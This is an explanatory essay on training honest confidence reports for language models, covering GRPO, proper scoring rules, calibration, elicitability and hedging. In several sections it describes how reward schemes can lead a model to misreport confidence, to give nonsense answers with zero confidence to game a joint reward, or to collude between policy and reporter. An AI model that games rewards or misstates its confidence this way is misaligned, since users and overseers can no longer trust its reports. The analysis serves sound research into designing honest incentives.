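# Can a separately trained confidence report be incentive compatible with a reward-maximizing policy?

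## What is a separately trained confidence report, and what would make it honest?

A confidence report is a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies an AI model's answer and states how likely the answer is to be right. Language models will write such a number on request, and developers can also train them to write a good one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. If one of them had added a confidence of 0.1, the reader would have known to look elsewhere. A confidence of 0.95 would have made the wrong answer more misleading.

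The confidence level a model reports depends heavily on its training. Developers train current models with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. A separately trained confidence report has its own training signal, based on how well the reported number matched the outcome. The question is whether the truthful number earns the most reward when the same system, or a closely connected one, is still rewarded for its answers.

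### Why a reward for right answers does not train the report

The standard way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a question, and a program compares the answer with a key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same question several times, often eight. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

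This procedure does not penalize wrong guesses. A model with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students facing a hard exam question. They also report that OpenAI's older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

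The same gap in the reward affects the confidence report. If the model writes a number after its answer and the reward is unchanged, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the number is 0.95 or 0.30. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward is the same for a confident correct answer as for a lucky guess. The number may still drift during training, because the same parameters produce it and the answer, but the reward doesn't depend on it.

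Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the drift in Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The share of problems it solved rose from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent, while its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up nearly certain of almost all its answers.

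The confidence in this measurement seems to be the probability the model assigns to its own text rather than a number it states, since the error figures reported with it match those Ma and colleagues list for that probability. A rise in this probability is unsurprising because the training makes rewarded text more probable. Claims about stated numbers need separate evidence.

### When the honest report is the best-paid one

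The *policy* is the model, or the part of it, that produces the answer and is trained to maximize reward for success. The *report* is the confidence number, q. The *reporter* produces that number and may be the policy itself, an added component or another model. The *grader* is the test, answer key or judge model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that the answer is right given the information available to the reporter.

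That last condition matters because, as Damani and colleagues note, an answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, so an all-knowing reporter would only ever write 0 or 1. A reporter with limited information and computing time remains uncertain, and p describes that uncertainty. A report is honest if q equals p.

A *proper scoring rule* scores a forecast against the outcome so that the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual belief. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, a report of 0.7 scores 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.21. A report of 0.9 averages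 0.25, and a report of 1 averages 0.30.

The squaring is essential here. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, an honest report of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 only 0.30, so the reporter would do best by exaggerating.

Economists call a reward scheme *incentive compatible* when no other behaviour gets more reward than honest reporting and best effort. The definition includes effort because a model can report its confidence honestly while giving worthless answers. For example, a model rewarded only by the Brier score on its own answers could answer every question with nonsense, report 0 confidence each time and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a milder form of this risk in rewards that score correctness and confidence together,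 some of which can favour a wrong answer because it is easy to predict that it will be wrong.

None of this requires a model to have beliefs or desires in the human sense. *Trustworthy AI*, Wu's (2025) dissertation on scoring rules, treats a predictor as a rational agent because training optimizes it for a score, however it works internally. This is a useful simplification, though training does not always produce the behaviour it assumes.

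### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Users never observe p, but they can check *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate of answers given with that confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that when a calibrated model reports 0.9, roughly nine in ten of those answers are right. An honest reporter is calibrated in the long run, but calibration does not guarantee honesty, as an example with ten answers shows.

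Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. If it reports 0.6 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which answers to trust. A better-informed reporter might give 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them right. These reports are just as well calibrated, and they also show the user which five answers contain most of the errors.

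Researchers therefore use two measures. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A perfect ECE is 0. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

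Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The better-informed reporter gives the right answer the higher number in 12 pairs, the lower number in 2, and the same number in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

| Reports on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
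| 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 on the six right answers, 0.8 on the four wrong | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 on every answer | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A reporter that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but its scores are far too high. AUROC doesn't detect this because it depends only on the ranking. A reporter that always gives 0.6 can have a perfect ECE if 60% of the answers are right, even though its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score responds to both faults but doesn't show which one is present.

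Constant certainty, the bottom row, occurs in practice. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness alone on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and then prompted it for a confidence score. It got 63.0 per cent of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A reporter that wrote 1.0 every time would get exactly these figures.

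Correctness-only training can lower ECE by raising accuracy toward a confidence that was already too high. Before training, the same model had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, because it was nearly as confident as it was afterwards but got only 39.7 per cent right. On six other data sets, where average accuracy hardly changed (53.3 per cent before, 53.9 after), ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The stated confidence of Qwen3-8B in the experiments of Ma and colleagues fits this pattern. Across their mathematics tests, its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy improved, while its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

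Rewarding the reporter for a low ECE would be a mistake, even though ECE is the usual measure, because a dishonest reporter can get a lower ECE than an honest one. Wu uses a pair of questions with success probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. An honest reporter gives those two numbers, each falls alone in its bin, and because every outcome is 0 or 1, the expected ECE is 0.375. A reporter that gives 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero when exactly one answer is right, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time, and 0.5 otherwise. Its expected ECE is about 0.19, half that of the honest reporter.

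Larger samples shrink the advantage but don't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicts a series of coin flips and then a series of events whose outcomes are certain. The forecaster can misreport some of the certain events to offset an uneven split of heads and tails, reaching an ECE of exactly zero, which honest reports would rarely achieve. The squared error does not reward such misreporting, according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), although it stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, as in the second row of the table.

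### Four ways to attach a report to a policy

Training methods differ mainly in how much the reporter shares with the policy. With a *joint reward* it shares everything: one model writes the answer and the number, and one reward trains both. The method of Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus the Brier penalty:

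R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer reported at 0.9 confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 if the reported confidence was 0.9 and −0.01 if it was 0.1. Because the whole output receives this total, the reported confidence affects the answer's reward.

*Separate rewards* for separate parts of one model's output remove that link. In Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), developed by Ma and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number. The text before the marker is rewarded only for correctness. The number is rewarded for being close to a target that combines the result of this attempt with the success rate of the whole group of attempts. Neither reward acts directly on the other's part of the output, but both change the same network.

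A *separate head or probe* is a small component that converts the policy's internal state into a number. Damani and colleagues tested the simplest kind, a linear function of the model's final layer, fitted after the policy had finished training. Such a probe cannot reason about the answer and can only use what the policy already represents, but fitting it doesn't change the policy's answers. Fan and colleagues use a less separate version. They reserve two tokens in the vocabulary and use the relative probability of the pair as the report. They train that quantity directly by regression while the policy continues to learn, so the two training signals have separate targets but shared parameters.

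The last arrangement is a *wholly separate model*. Damani and colleagues took a fresh copy of the base model the policy started from, gave it each question and the policy's written solution, and trained it to predict whether the solution was right. This reporter receives the policy's text but not its internal state, and it requires a second large model in both training and use.

Training can also handle the two tasks at different times. ReDoubt, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compare, first trains the model to answer correctly, then tunes only the confidence.

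### What a reward favours and what training reaches

A reward is incentive compatible if honest reporting maximizes it, but training may never reach that maximum. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. That reward is strictly proper, but under ordinary GRPO the forecasts were still badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. When Bereket and Leskovec removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, ECE fell to about 0.04.

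The reward was identical in both runs. The division had exaggerated the benefit of extreme forecasts, and the distortion grew as the forecasts became more extreme. In a toy version with known probabilities, the forecasts moved to the highest or lowest number available.

Habit is another obstacle, because a model learns only from the numbers it happens to try. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses. They also proved that the strength of the training signal for any particular number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. A model that nearly always writes 0.95 can therefore keep doing so for a long time, even when 0.4 would earn a higher reward.

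For these reasons, a model's miscalibration is only weak evidence that the reward used to train it is flawed. Good calibration doesn't prove the reward is sound either, since the reward may have a dishonest optimum that training hasn't reached. Holding the reward fixed and changing the algorithm, as Bereket and Leskovec did, can help distinguish a bad incentive from a failure of optimization.

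## What can a reporter be paid to tell truthfully?

A reporter's incentives are simplest when it only reports. Suppose the policy no longer changes and has already written its answer, and the designer rewards the reporter by a rule announced in advance. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) note in *Predicting Your Own Effort* that proper scoring rules typically require that the outcome become known and that the forecaster have no influence over it. Both conditions hold here. The second condition fails if the reporter also chooses the answer, or if its report changes what happens next.

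### The convex curve behind a proper scoring rule

Let y be 1 if the answer succeeds and 0 if it fails. Apart from technicalities about infinite scores, every proper scoring rule for such an outcome has the same form:

S(q, y) = G(q) + G′(q)(y − q)

Here S is a reward, so higher is better. G is a convex function, meaning its graph curves upward or runs straight, and G′(q) is its slope at q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result to McCarthy, who characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Savage gave the representation its familiar form in 1971, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version.

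The formula is easier to follow as a picture. A report of q picks out the straight line that touches the curve G at the point q. If the answer succeeds, the reporter receives the height of that line at 1. If it fails, the reporter receives the height at 0. A reporter who believes the success probability is p therefore expects to receive the height of the line at p:

p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0) = G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)

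A convex curve never falls below any of its tangent lines, so this expected reward can't exceed G(p). The honest report, q = p, has an expected reward of exactly G(p), because the tangent drawn at p touches the curve there. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent passes below it at p, so no other report does as well.

Conversely, every proper rule has a convex G, where G(p) is the reward an honest reporter expects at p. Under any payment rule, the expected reward from a particular report is a straight line in p. If honesty is always best, an honest reporter's expected reward at each p is the highest value any of these lines reaches there, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex.

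For the Brier score, negated to make it a reward, the curve is G(q) = q² − q and its slope is 2q − 1. Substituting these recovers the negated score, which is −(1 − q)² after a success and −q² after a failure. The table shows the tangent lines for four reports when the true success probability is 0.7.

| Report q | Height of the curve at q | Slope of the tangent | Height of the tangent at 0.7 | Cost of misreporting |
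|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.4 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The penalty in the last column is always (q − p)². It is the same for overconfidence and underconfidence of equal size, and very small near the truth. For example, the penalty for reporting 0.65 instead of 0.70 is only 0.0025.

Other curves penalize misreports differently. The logarithmic score, which Bereket and Leskovec used to train their gene forecaster, comes from G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). At p = 0.7, a report of 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.08 compared with a truthful report, and a report of 0.9 lowers it by 0.15, so the penalty is larger for overconfidence than for equal underconfidence. A report of 1 has an infinite expected penalty because the answer might be wrong.

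A curve with straight stretches gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Its curve is a V with the tip at 0.5. At p = 0.7, any report above 0.5 scores 0.7 on average, so the reporter can do no better than reporting 0.7 truthfully but would do just as well reporting 0.99.

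Strict properness makes a reporter honest about what it believes, but that belief may contain little information. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study a forecaster who must predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. The forecaster can flip the coin today, at a fixed cost per flip. A forecaster who never flips and reports 0.5 is as honest as one who flips thousands of times and reports the bias almost exactly. Under the Brier score, the average penalty falls from 0.25 with no flips to 0.22 after one flip, and to 0.17 for a forecaster who knows the bias.

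Neyman and colleagues prove that an extra flip raises the expected reward, before its cost, under every strictly proper rule. The size of the increase depends on how sharply the curve bends. The best shape for encouraging effort isn't necessarily the best for eliciting fine distinctions. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, consider payments between 0 and 1 to a forecaster who either gathers evidence or doesn't. A V-shaped curve with its tip at the forecaster's prior expectation gives the strongest incentive to gather it. If that expectation is 0.5, this is the zero-one shape, under which 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule restores a strict but tiny preference for honesty. They also find that a quadratic rule, the same type as the Brier score, stays within a constant factor of the best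 rule a designer could choose without knowing the prior.

### Changes that preserve honesty and changes that destroy it

A designer can multiply a proper scoring rule by any positive constant, or add any amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. Many other adjustments that look just as harmless do change it.

Weighting the penalty by outcome is a common way to break a scoring rule that rewards truthful reports. Suppose a designer worries about confident mistakes and triples the squared penalty whenever the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, the reporter now minimizes 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.9q², and its best report q is about 0.44. Gneiting (2011) proves in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a weight that depends on the outcome makes the forecaster report as if the probabilities had been multiplied by the weights and rescaled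 to sum to one. The designer can recover p because each value of p leads to a different report, but a user who reads 0.44 as the probability that the answer is right will badly underestimate its 70 per cent chance.

Clipping does more damage because it can remove all the information from the report. Suppose the reporter cannot change the answer, and a designer clips the joint reward of Damani and colleagues, y − (q − y)², by raising every negative total to zero. A wrong answer then earns 0 whatever the report, and a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which is highest at q = 1. The reporter therefore does best by claiming certainty about every answer that has any chance of being right.

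Normalizing is harder to judge. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They credit Murphy with showing in 1973 that, for the Brier version, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. GRPO similarly divides by a group's standard deviation, which made Bereket and Leskovec's forecaster overconfident, and a GRPO group often contains only eight attempts.

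### What makes a quantity elicitable

A designer may want to know something other than p. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes its true value the uniquely best report. Gneiting credits the idea to Osband's unpublished 1985 work and the term to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008).

The scoring rule determines which quantity a forecaster should report to get the best expected score, regardless of the instructions. Squared error elicits the mean of the forecaster's belief. For a 0-or-1 outcome, that mean is p, the probability the forecaster assigns to 1, which is why the Brier score elicits honest probabilities. Absolute error elicits the median, which for the same outcome is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it.

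Absolute error, the penalty that rewarded exaggeration at p = 0.7, is the distance between the report and the outcome. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, so at every p above 0.5 the expected penalty keeps falling until q reaches 1, though only slowly when p is 0.51. This rule therefore rewards the reporter for truthfully reporting which outcome is more likely, rather than how likely it is.

This is a practical problem even for ordinary numerical forecasts. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the true expected value each day and reported it, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician's average error was lower, at 5.07 against 7.61. Under absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards reporting the median, which was much lower than the mean the statistician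 reported.

Some quantities are not elicitable under any rule, and many of these fail a simple test. If an elicitable quantity has the same value under two probability distributions, it must also have that value under every mixture of the two. This is because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under its two parts. If a report t is best under each part, it is also best under the mixture, so t must be the quantity's value under the mixture. Gneiting presents this result as a variant of results by Osband and by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

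The variance fails this test. For an outcome that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, the variance is p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0.16 at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. An equal mixture of the two has p = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Any rule that made 0.16 the best report in the first two cases would also make it the best report for the mixture, where it is false.

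So a designer cannot get a truthful report of an outcome's variance by asking for the variance alone and rewarding the answer. The usual solution is to elicit other quantities and calculate the variance from them. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) explains that this generally takes two reports, the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square. For a pass-or-fail outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, the two means are equal because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so one report is enough. The designer elicits the probability of passing, p, and computes the variance as p(1 − p).

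Partial credit makes the second report useful again. Suppose a grader scores a program by the share of tests it passes. One program is certain to pass half the tests, while another is equally likely to pass all or none. Both have a mean score of 0.5, but the mean squared score is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so their variances are 0 and 0.25. A confidence report of the expected score alone would not distinguish them.

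Passing the mixture test doesn't guarantee that a quantity is elicitable. Frongillo and Waggoner describe the mode, the most likely value, as the standard cautionary example. If two distributions have the same mode, any mixture of them has it too, yet no scoring rule elicits the mode of a continuous quantity. For right-or-wrong answers, however, the zero-one score does elicit the mode, which is the more likely verdict.

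### Which probability of success?

The phrase "probability of success" is ambiguous, which affects what a designer can reward a reporter for. It may mean the chance that this particular answer is right, or the chance that the model would answer the same question correctly on a fresh attempt, which is useful for deciding which model to send a question to. Someone assessing a system's capabilities wants the chance that it would have succeeded if it had tried its hardest.

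The probability that a particular answer is right can be very different from the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed. Suppose a policy solves a certain equation in a quarter of its attempts. In the current attempt, the reporter has substituted the policy's solution back into the equation and found that it fits. The reporter might reasonably put the chance that this answer is right at 0.95 while leaving the chance for a fresh attempt at 0.25.

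| What the designer wants to know | Outcome that can score the report | Best report in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | The verdict on this answer | 0.95 |
| Would the model get this question right on a fresh attempt? | The verdict on another, independent attempt | 0.25 |
| Would the model get it right at full effort? | None, unless the model already makes full effort | Payment cannot determine it |

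The outcome used for scoring matters more than the wording of the request. If a prompt asks how often the model would solve the problem, but training compares the number with the verdict on the current answer, the report with the highest expected reward is still 0.95. DCPO's target mixes this attempt's result with the group's success rate, so the best report is a mix too. With equal weights and a squared-error reward, it would be about 0.60 in the example, which is neither the probability that this answer is correct nor the model's success rate on the problem. The mix might still be a useful training target, since a group average is less noisy than a single verdict, but a user would need to know what the number means.

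Paying for a truthful report about full effort is harder, because the relevant outcome may never occur. The verdicts look the same whether a policy solves 40 per cent of a set of problems at its best or could solve 90 per cent but tries only hard enough to solve 40 per cent. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) provides the general framework for such cases. Payments can depend only on the report and the data the designer observes. If two beliefs assign the same probabilities to all possible data, a reporter expects the same payment for any given report under either belief, so no scheme can give it a strict reason to report them differently.

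Bacon and colleagues face this problem with software engineers and solve it by changing the worker's incentives as well as the forecaster's. They want a manager to predict how long a task would take if the worker made a full effort. A worker can always take longer than necessary, so they first require that the worker's score never rise with the time taken. Once full effort is a best choice for the worker, the observed completion time is the time under full effort, and an ordinary proper scoring rule elicits the manager's expectation of it. For an AI model, the corresponding step would be to ensure that the policy makes a full effort. A scoring rule attached to the report can't do that when the reporter has no influence over the policy.

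### How sure is the reporter of its own number?

Two reporters can both give a probability of 0.5 for different reasons. One may have been trained on many problems of this kind, which the policy solves half the time. The other may have been trained on none, and treat it as equally likely that the policy understands the method and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or misunderstands it and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A user deciding whether to run more tests would want to know which reason is behind the 0.5.

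A single outcome cannot distinguish them, because each expects the next attempt to succeed with probability 0.5 and therefore expects the same payment from a given report under any payment rule. Azrieli and colleagues illustrate this with a regulator that relies on a pharmaceutical company's own assessment of a new drug. If the regulator can test the drug on one random patient, it can pay the company in a way that rewards revealing its average estimate of the share of people the drug helps. But it cannot use that test to reward the company for revealing how uncertain the estimate is.

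Asking about a second attempt distinguishes the two reporters. The experienced reporter is sure that the policy's success rate on the question, θ, is 0.5, so it puts the chance that two independent attempts both succeed at 0.25. The inexperienced reporter thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so it puts that chance at the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 0.41. A designer can ask each reporter for the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that two both succeed, and score each answer with the Brier rule. The second answer minus the square of the first is the variance of the reporter's belief about θ, which is 0 for the experienced reporter and 0.16 for the inexperienced one.

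Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, develop the theory of scoring one report against several outcomes at once. They credit Frongillo and colleagues with a 2015 proposal to elicit a forecaster's confidence about a coin's bias by flipping the coin twice. They also give a direct way to elicit an outcome's variance as a single number. Where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes, the designer penalizes the report r by

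(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, ½(y₁ − y₂)² is one half when the two attempts disagree and zero when they agree. For a known success rate θ, its average is the variance, θ(1 − θ). No rule based on a single outcome can elicit the variance alone.

When the reporter is unsure of θ, this penalty elicits the average of θ(1 − θ) over the reporter's belief, which is 0.25 for the experienced reporter and 0.09 for the inexperienced one. The remaining 0.16 of the inexperienced reporter's total variance comes from not knowing the policy's success rate, and more evidence could reduce it. The experienced reporter's uncertainty comes entirely from chance variation between attempts, so studying the success rate further would not reduce it.

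Grading more attempts lets the designer elicit more of the reporter's belief about its success rate θ, but not all of it. With n attempts, the probability of each possible number of successes depends on that belief only through the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. The designer can pay for truthful reports of those averages and anything calculated from them. Azrieli and colleagues find that no finite number of attempts is enough to elicit the belief's median or mode. No payment rule can therefore guarantee an exactly truthful answer to a request such as "give the most likely value of your success rate".

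Group-based training methods such as GRPO already generate several attempts at each question, so they provide pairs of outcomes with little extra computation. The attempts must come from the same version of the policy, and the reporter must not have seen the ones used to score it. These pairs help only with reports about the policy's success rate on a question. If the report is about an answer the policy has already written, checking that answer against the same key a second time gives the same result. A reporter that gives 0.5 for that answer may have checked it carefully or barely looked at it, and the designer cannot tell which from the outcome.

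### When a reward for success distorts the report

All of these results assume that the reporter maximizes its average payment, which economists call being *risk neutral*. A risk-neutral reporter values a certain 50 dollars and a 50% chance of 100 dollars equally. Wu states this assumption explicitly, as do Bacon and colleagues.

A separate reward for success doesn't change a risk-neutral reporter's best report, as long as the reporter can't affect the outcome. Suppose it receives an extra reward b whenever the policy succeeds, which happens with probability p. Its expected total reward is bp plus its expected score. Since bp doesn't depend on the report, the best report is still p, however large b is. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, so risk neutrality is a reasonable first assumption about a trained reporter. The assumption fails if training clips the total reward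 or rescales it by a quantity that depends on the outcomes, because training then no longer maximizes the average of the original reward.

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they value an extra dollar less when they already have many. A risk-averse forecaster who gains from the policy's success has a reason to use the report as insurance, because understating the probability of success brings a better score if the policy fails, which is when the forecaster has least. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) showed that such outside stakes can influence the probabilities people state under scoring rules and other elicitation methods.

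The size of the distortion is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 − (q − y)² dollars, plus a bonus if the policy succeeds, and has no other money. Suppose also that the value it places on money grows with the logarithm of the amount. The best report then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × (money after failure)/(money after success)

With p = 0.7, the best reports are as follows.

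| Bonus for success | Risk-neutral forecaster | Risk-averse forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 1 dollar | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 dollars | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Even without a bonus, the risk-averse forecaster shifts its report toward 0.5, because this makes the payments after success and failure more equal. With a bonus of 3 dollars, it reports that failure is more likely than success, although it believes the opposite. The distortion depends on how large the payments are relative to the forecaster's existing wealth. With 100 dollars in hand and a bonus of 1 dollar, the same forecaster would report almost exactly 0.70.

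In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people hedge in this way. Laboratory experiments often pay participants both for their decisions in a game and for accurate predictions about it. The researchers compared this design with one that randomly pays for only one of the two, so that one can't insure the other. They found little hedging in general, but many participants did hedge when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive was strong.

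Another remedy is to pay the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize, and let the score set the probability of winning. Economists call the version based on the quadratic score the *binarized scoring rule*. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing and cares only about their overall chance of getting it should maximize that chance, whatever their attitude to risk, so in theory truthful reporting is their best strategy.

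*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested how people respond to the binarized scoring rule. Participants made more false reports when they were given information about the incentives, and these reports tended toward the centre of the scale. In a separate test, participants chose directly among the payments the rule offers, without reporting a belief. Most did not choose the payment that maximized their chance of winning.

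The shape of the quadratic rule may be part of the explanation. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 − (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 lowers their average chance of winning by only one percentage point, by their own estimate. Their chance of winning if the event doesn't happen rises from 51 to 64 per cent, which may seem worthwhile to someone who doesn't work out the average. A model in training has no such intuition, but its reward has the same shape. When its report is close to the true probability, the average penalty for the error is much smaller than the random variation in reward from one right or wrong answer to the next.

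## Does paying for the answer and the report separately remove the conflict?

When one reward pays for both a right answer and an accurate confidence report, the two aims can conflict. If the accuracy of the report has too much weight, a joint reward can favour an answer that is sure to be wrong, because its outcome is easy to predict. Separate rewards are meant to remove this incentive. The policy receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the report. The reporter receives −k(q − a)² for reporting confidence q, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and k is any positive weight.

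Suppose the policy can give either a serious answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, or nonsense. With k = 3, a joint reward averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12 for the serious answer with an honest report. Nonsense with a report of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the joint reward favors nonsense. With separate rewards, the policy averages 0.6 for the serious answer and 0 for nonsense, so it gives the serious answer, and the reporter then does best by reporting 0.6. Both choices would be the same with k = 30. The reporter would have scored higher on nonsense, but it doesn't choose the answer, and the policy gets no reward for making the reporter's task easier.

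Caspar Oesterheld has proposed this division of labour for decisions in general. One predictor recommends an action, and another, which knows the recommendation, forecasts what will happen if the decision maker follows it. The decision maker takes the recommended action, then pays the recommender in proportion to how good the outcome was and the forecaster by a proper scoring rule. Both do best by being honest, even if they have different information. The forecaster reports second because otherwise it might gain by steering the recommender towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict.

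Separate rewards also allow forecasts that give more than a single number. Suppose a grader scores programs by the share of tests they pass, and the designer wants a probability for every possible score. One program is certain to pass 40 per cent of the tests. Another has a 0.6 chance of passing all of them and a 0.4 chance of passing none, so its average score is 0.6. The Brier penalty for a full forecast adds up the squared errors over all possible scores. For an honest forecast, it is 0 for the first program and averages 0.48 for the second. A joint reward that subtracts this penalty from the score therefore averages 0.40 for the first program and 0.12 for the second, even though the second has the higher average score.

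Lowering the weight of the penalty makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't eliminate them. At a weight of 0.1, the joint reward still favours a program certain to pass 56 per cent of the tests over one that averages 60 per cent. Every strictly proper rule for full forecasts has this defect, because the expected reward for an honest forecast is strictly convex in the forecast and so can't depend on the average score alone. According to Oesterheld, a single adviser can in general be induced to reveal only the best action and its expected value. With separate rewards, the policy picks the program that averages 60 per cent and the reporter describes its risks.

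The argument has several assumptions:

- The policy and the reporter each maximize only their own average reward.
- The report can't change whether the answer succeeds, either directly or through what a reader does with it.
- The policy gains nothing, inside or outside training, from one report rather than another.
- The grader's verdict arrives whatever the report was, and it measures what the designer means by success.

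The first of these is doubtful whenever the policy and the reporter can cooperate or are the same network.

### A worker and a manager who can collude

Bacon and colleagues used a model of software engineers to analyse cooperation between an answerer and a forecaster. In the model, a worker who knows something about a task talks to a manager, who may know something else. The manager then forecasts how long the task will take. Finally, the worker does the task, either as fast as possible or more slowly. The company sees only the forecast and the completion time, and uses them to score both people.

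Bacon and colleagues want scores that lead the worker to share information honestly and make full effort, and lead the manager to report the expected time at full effort. They also want to ensure that the two can't raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

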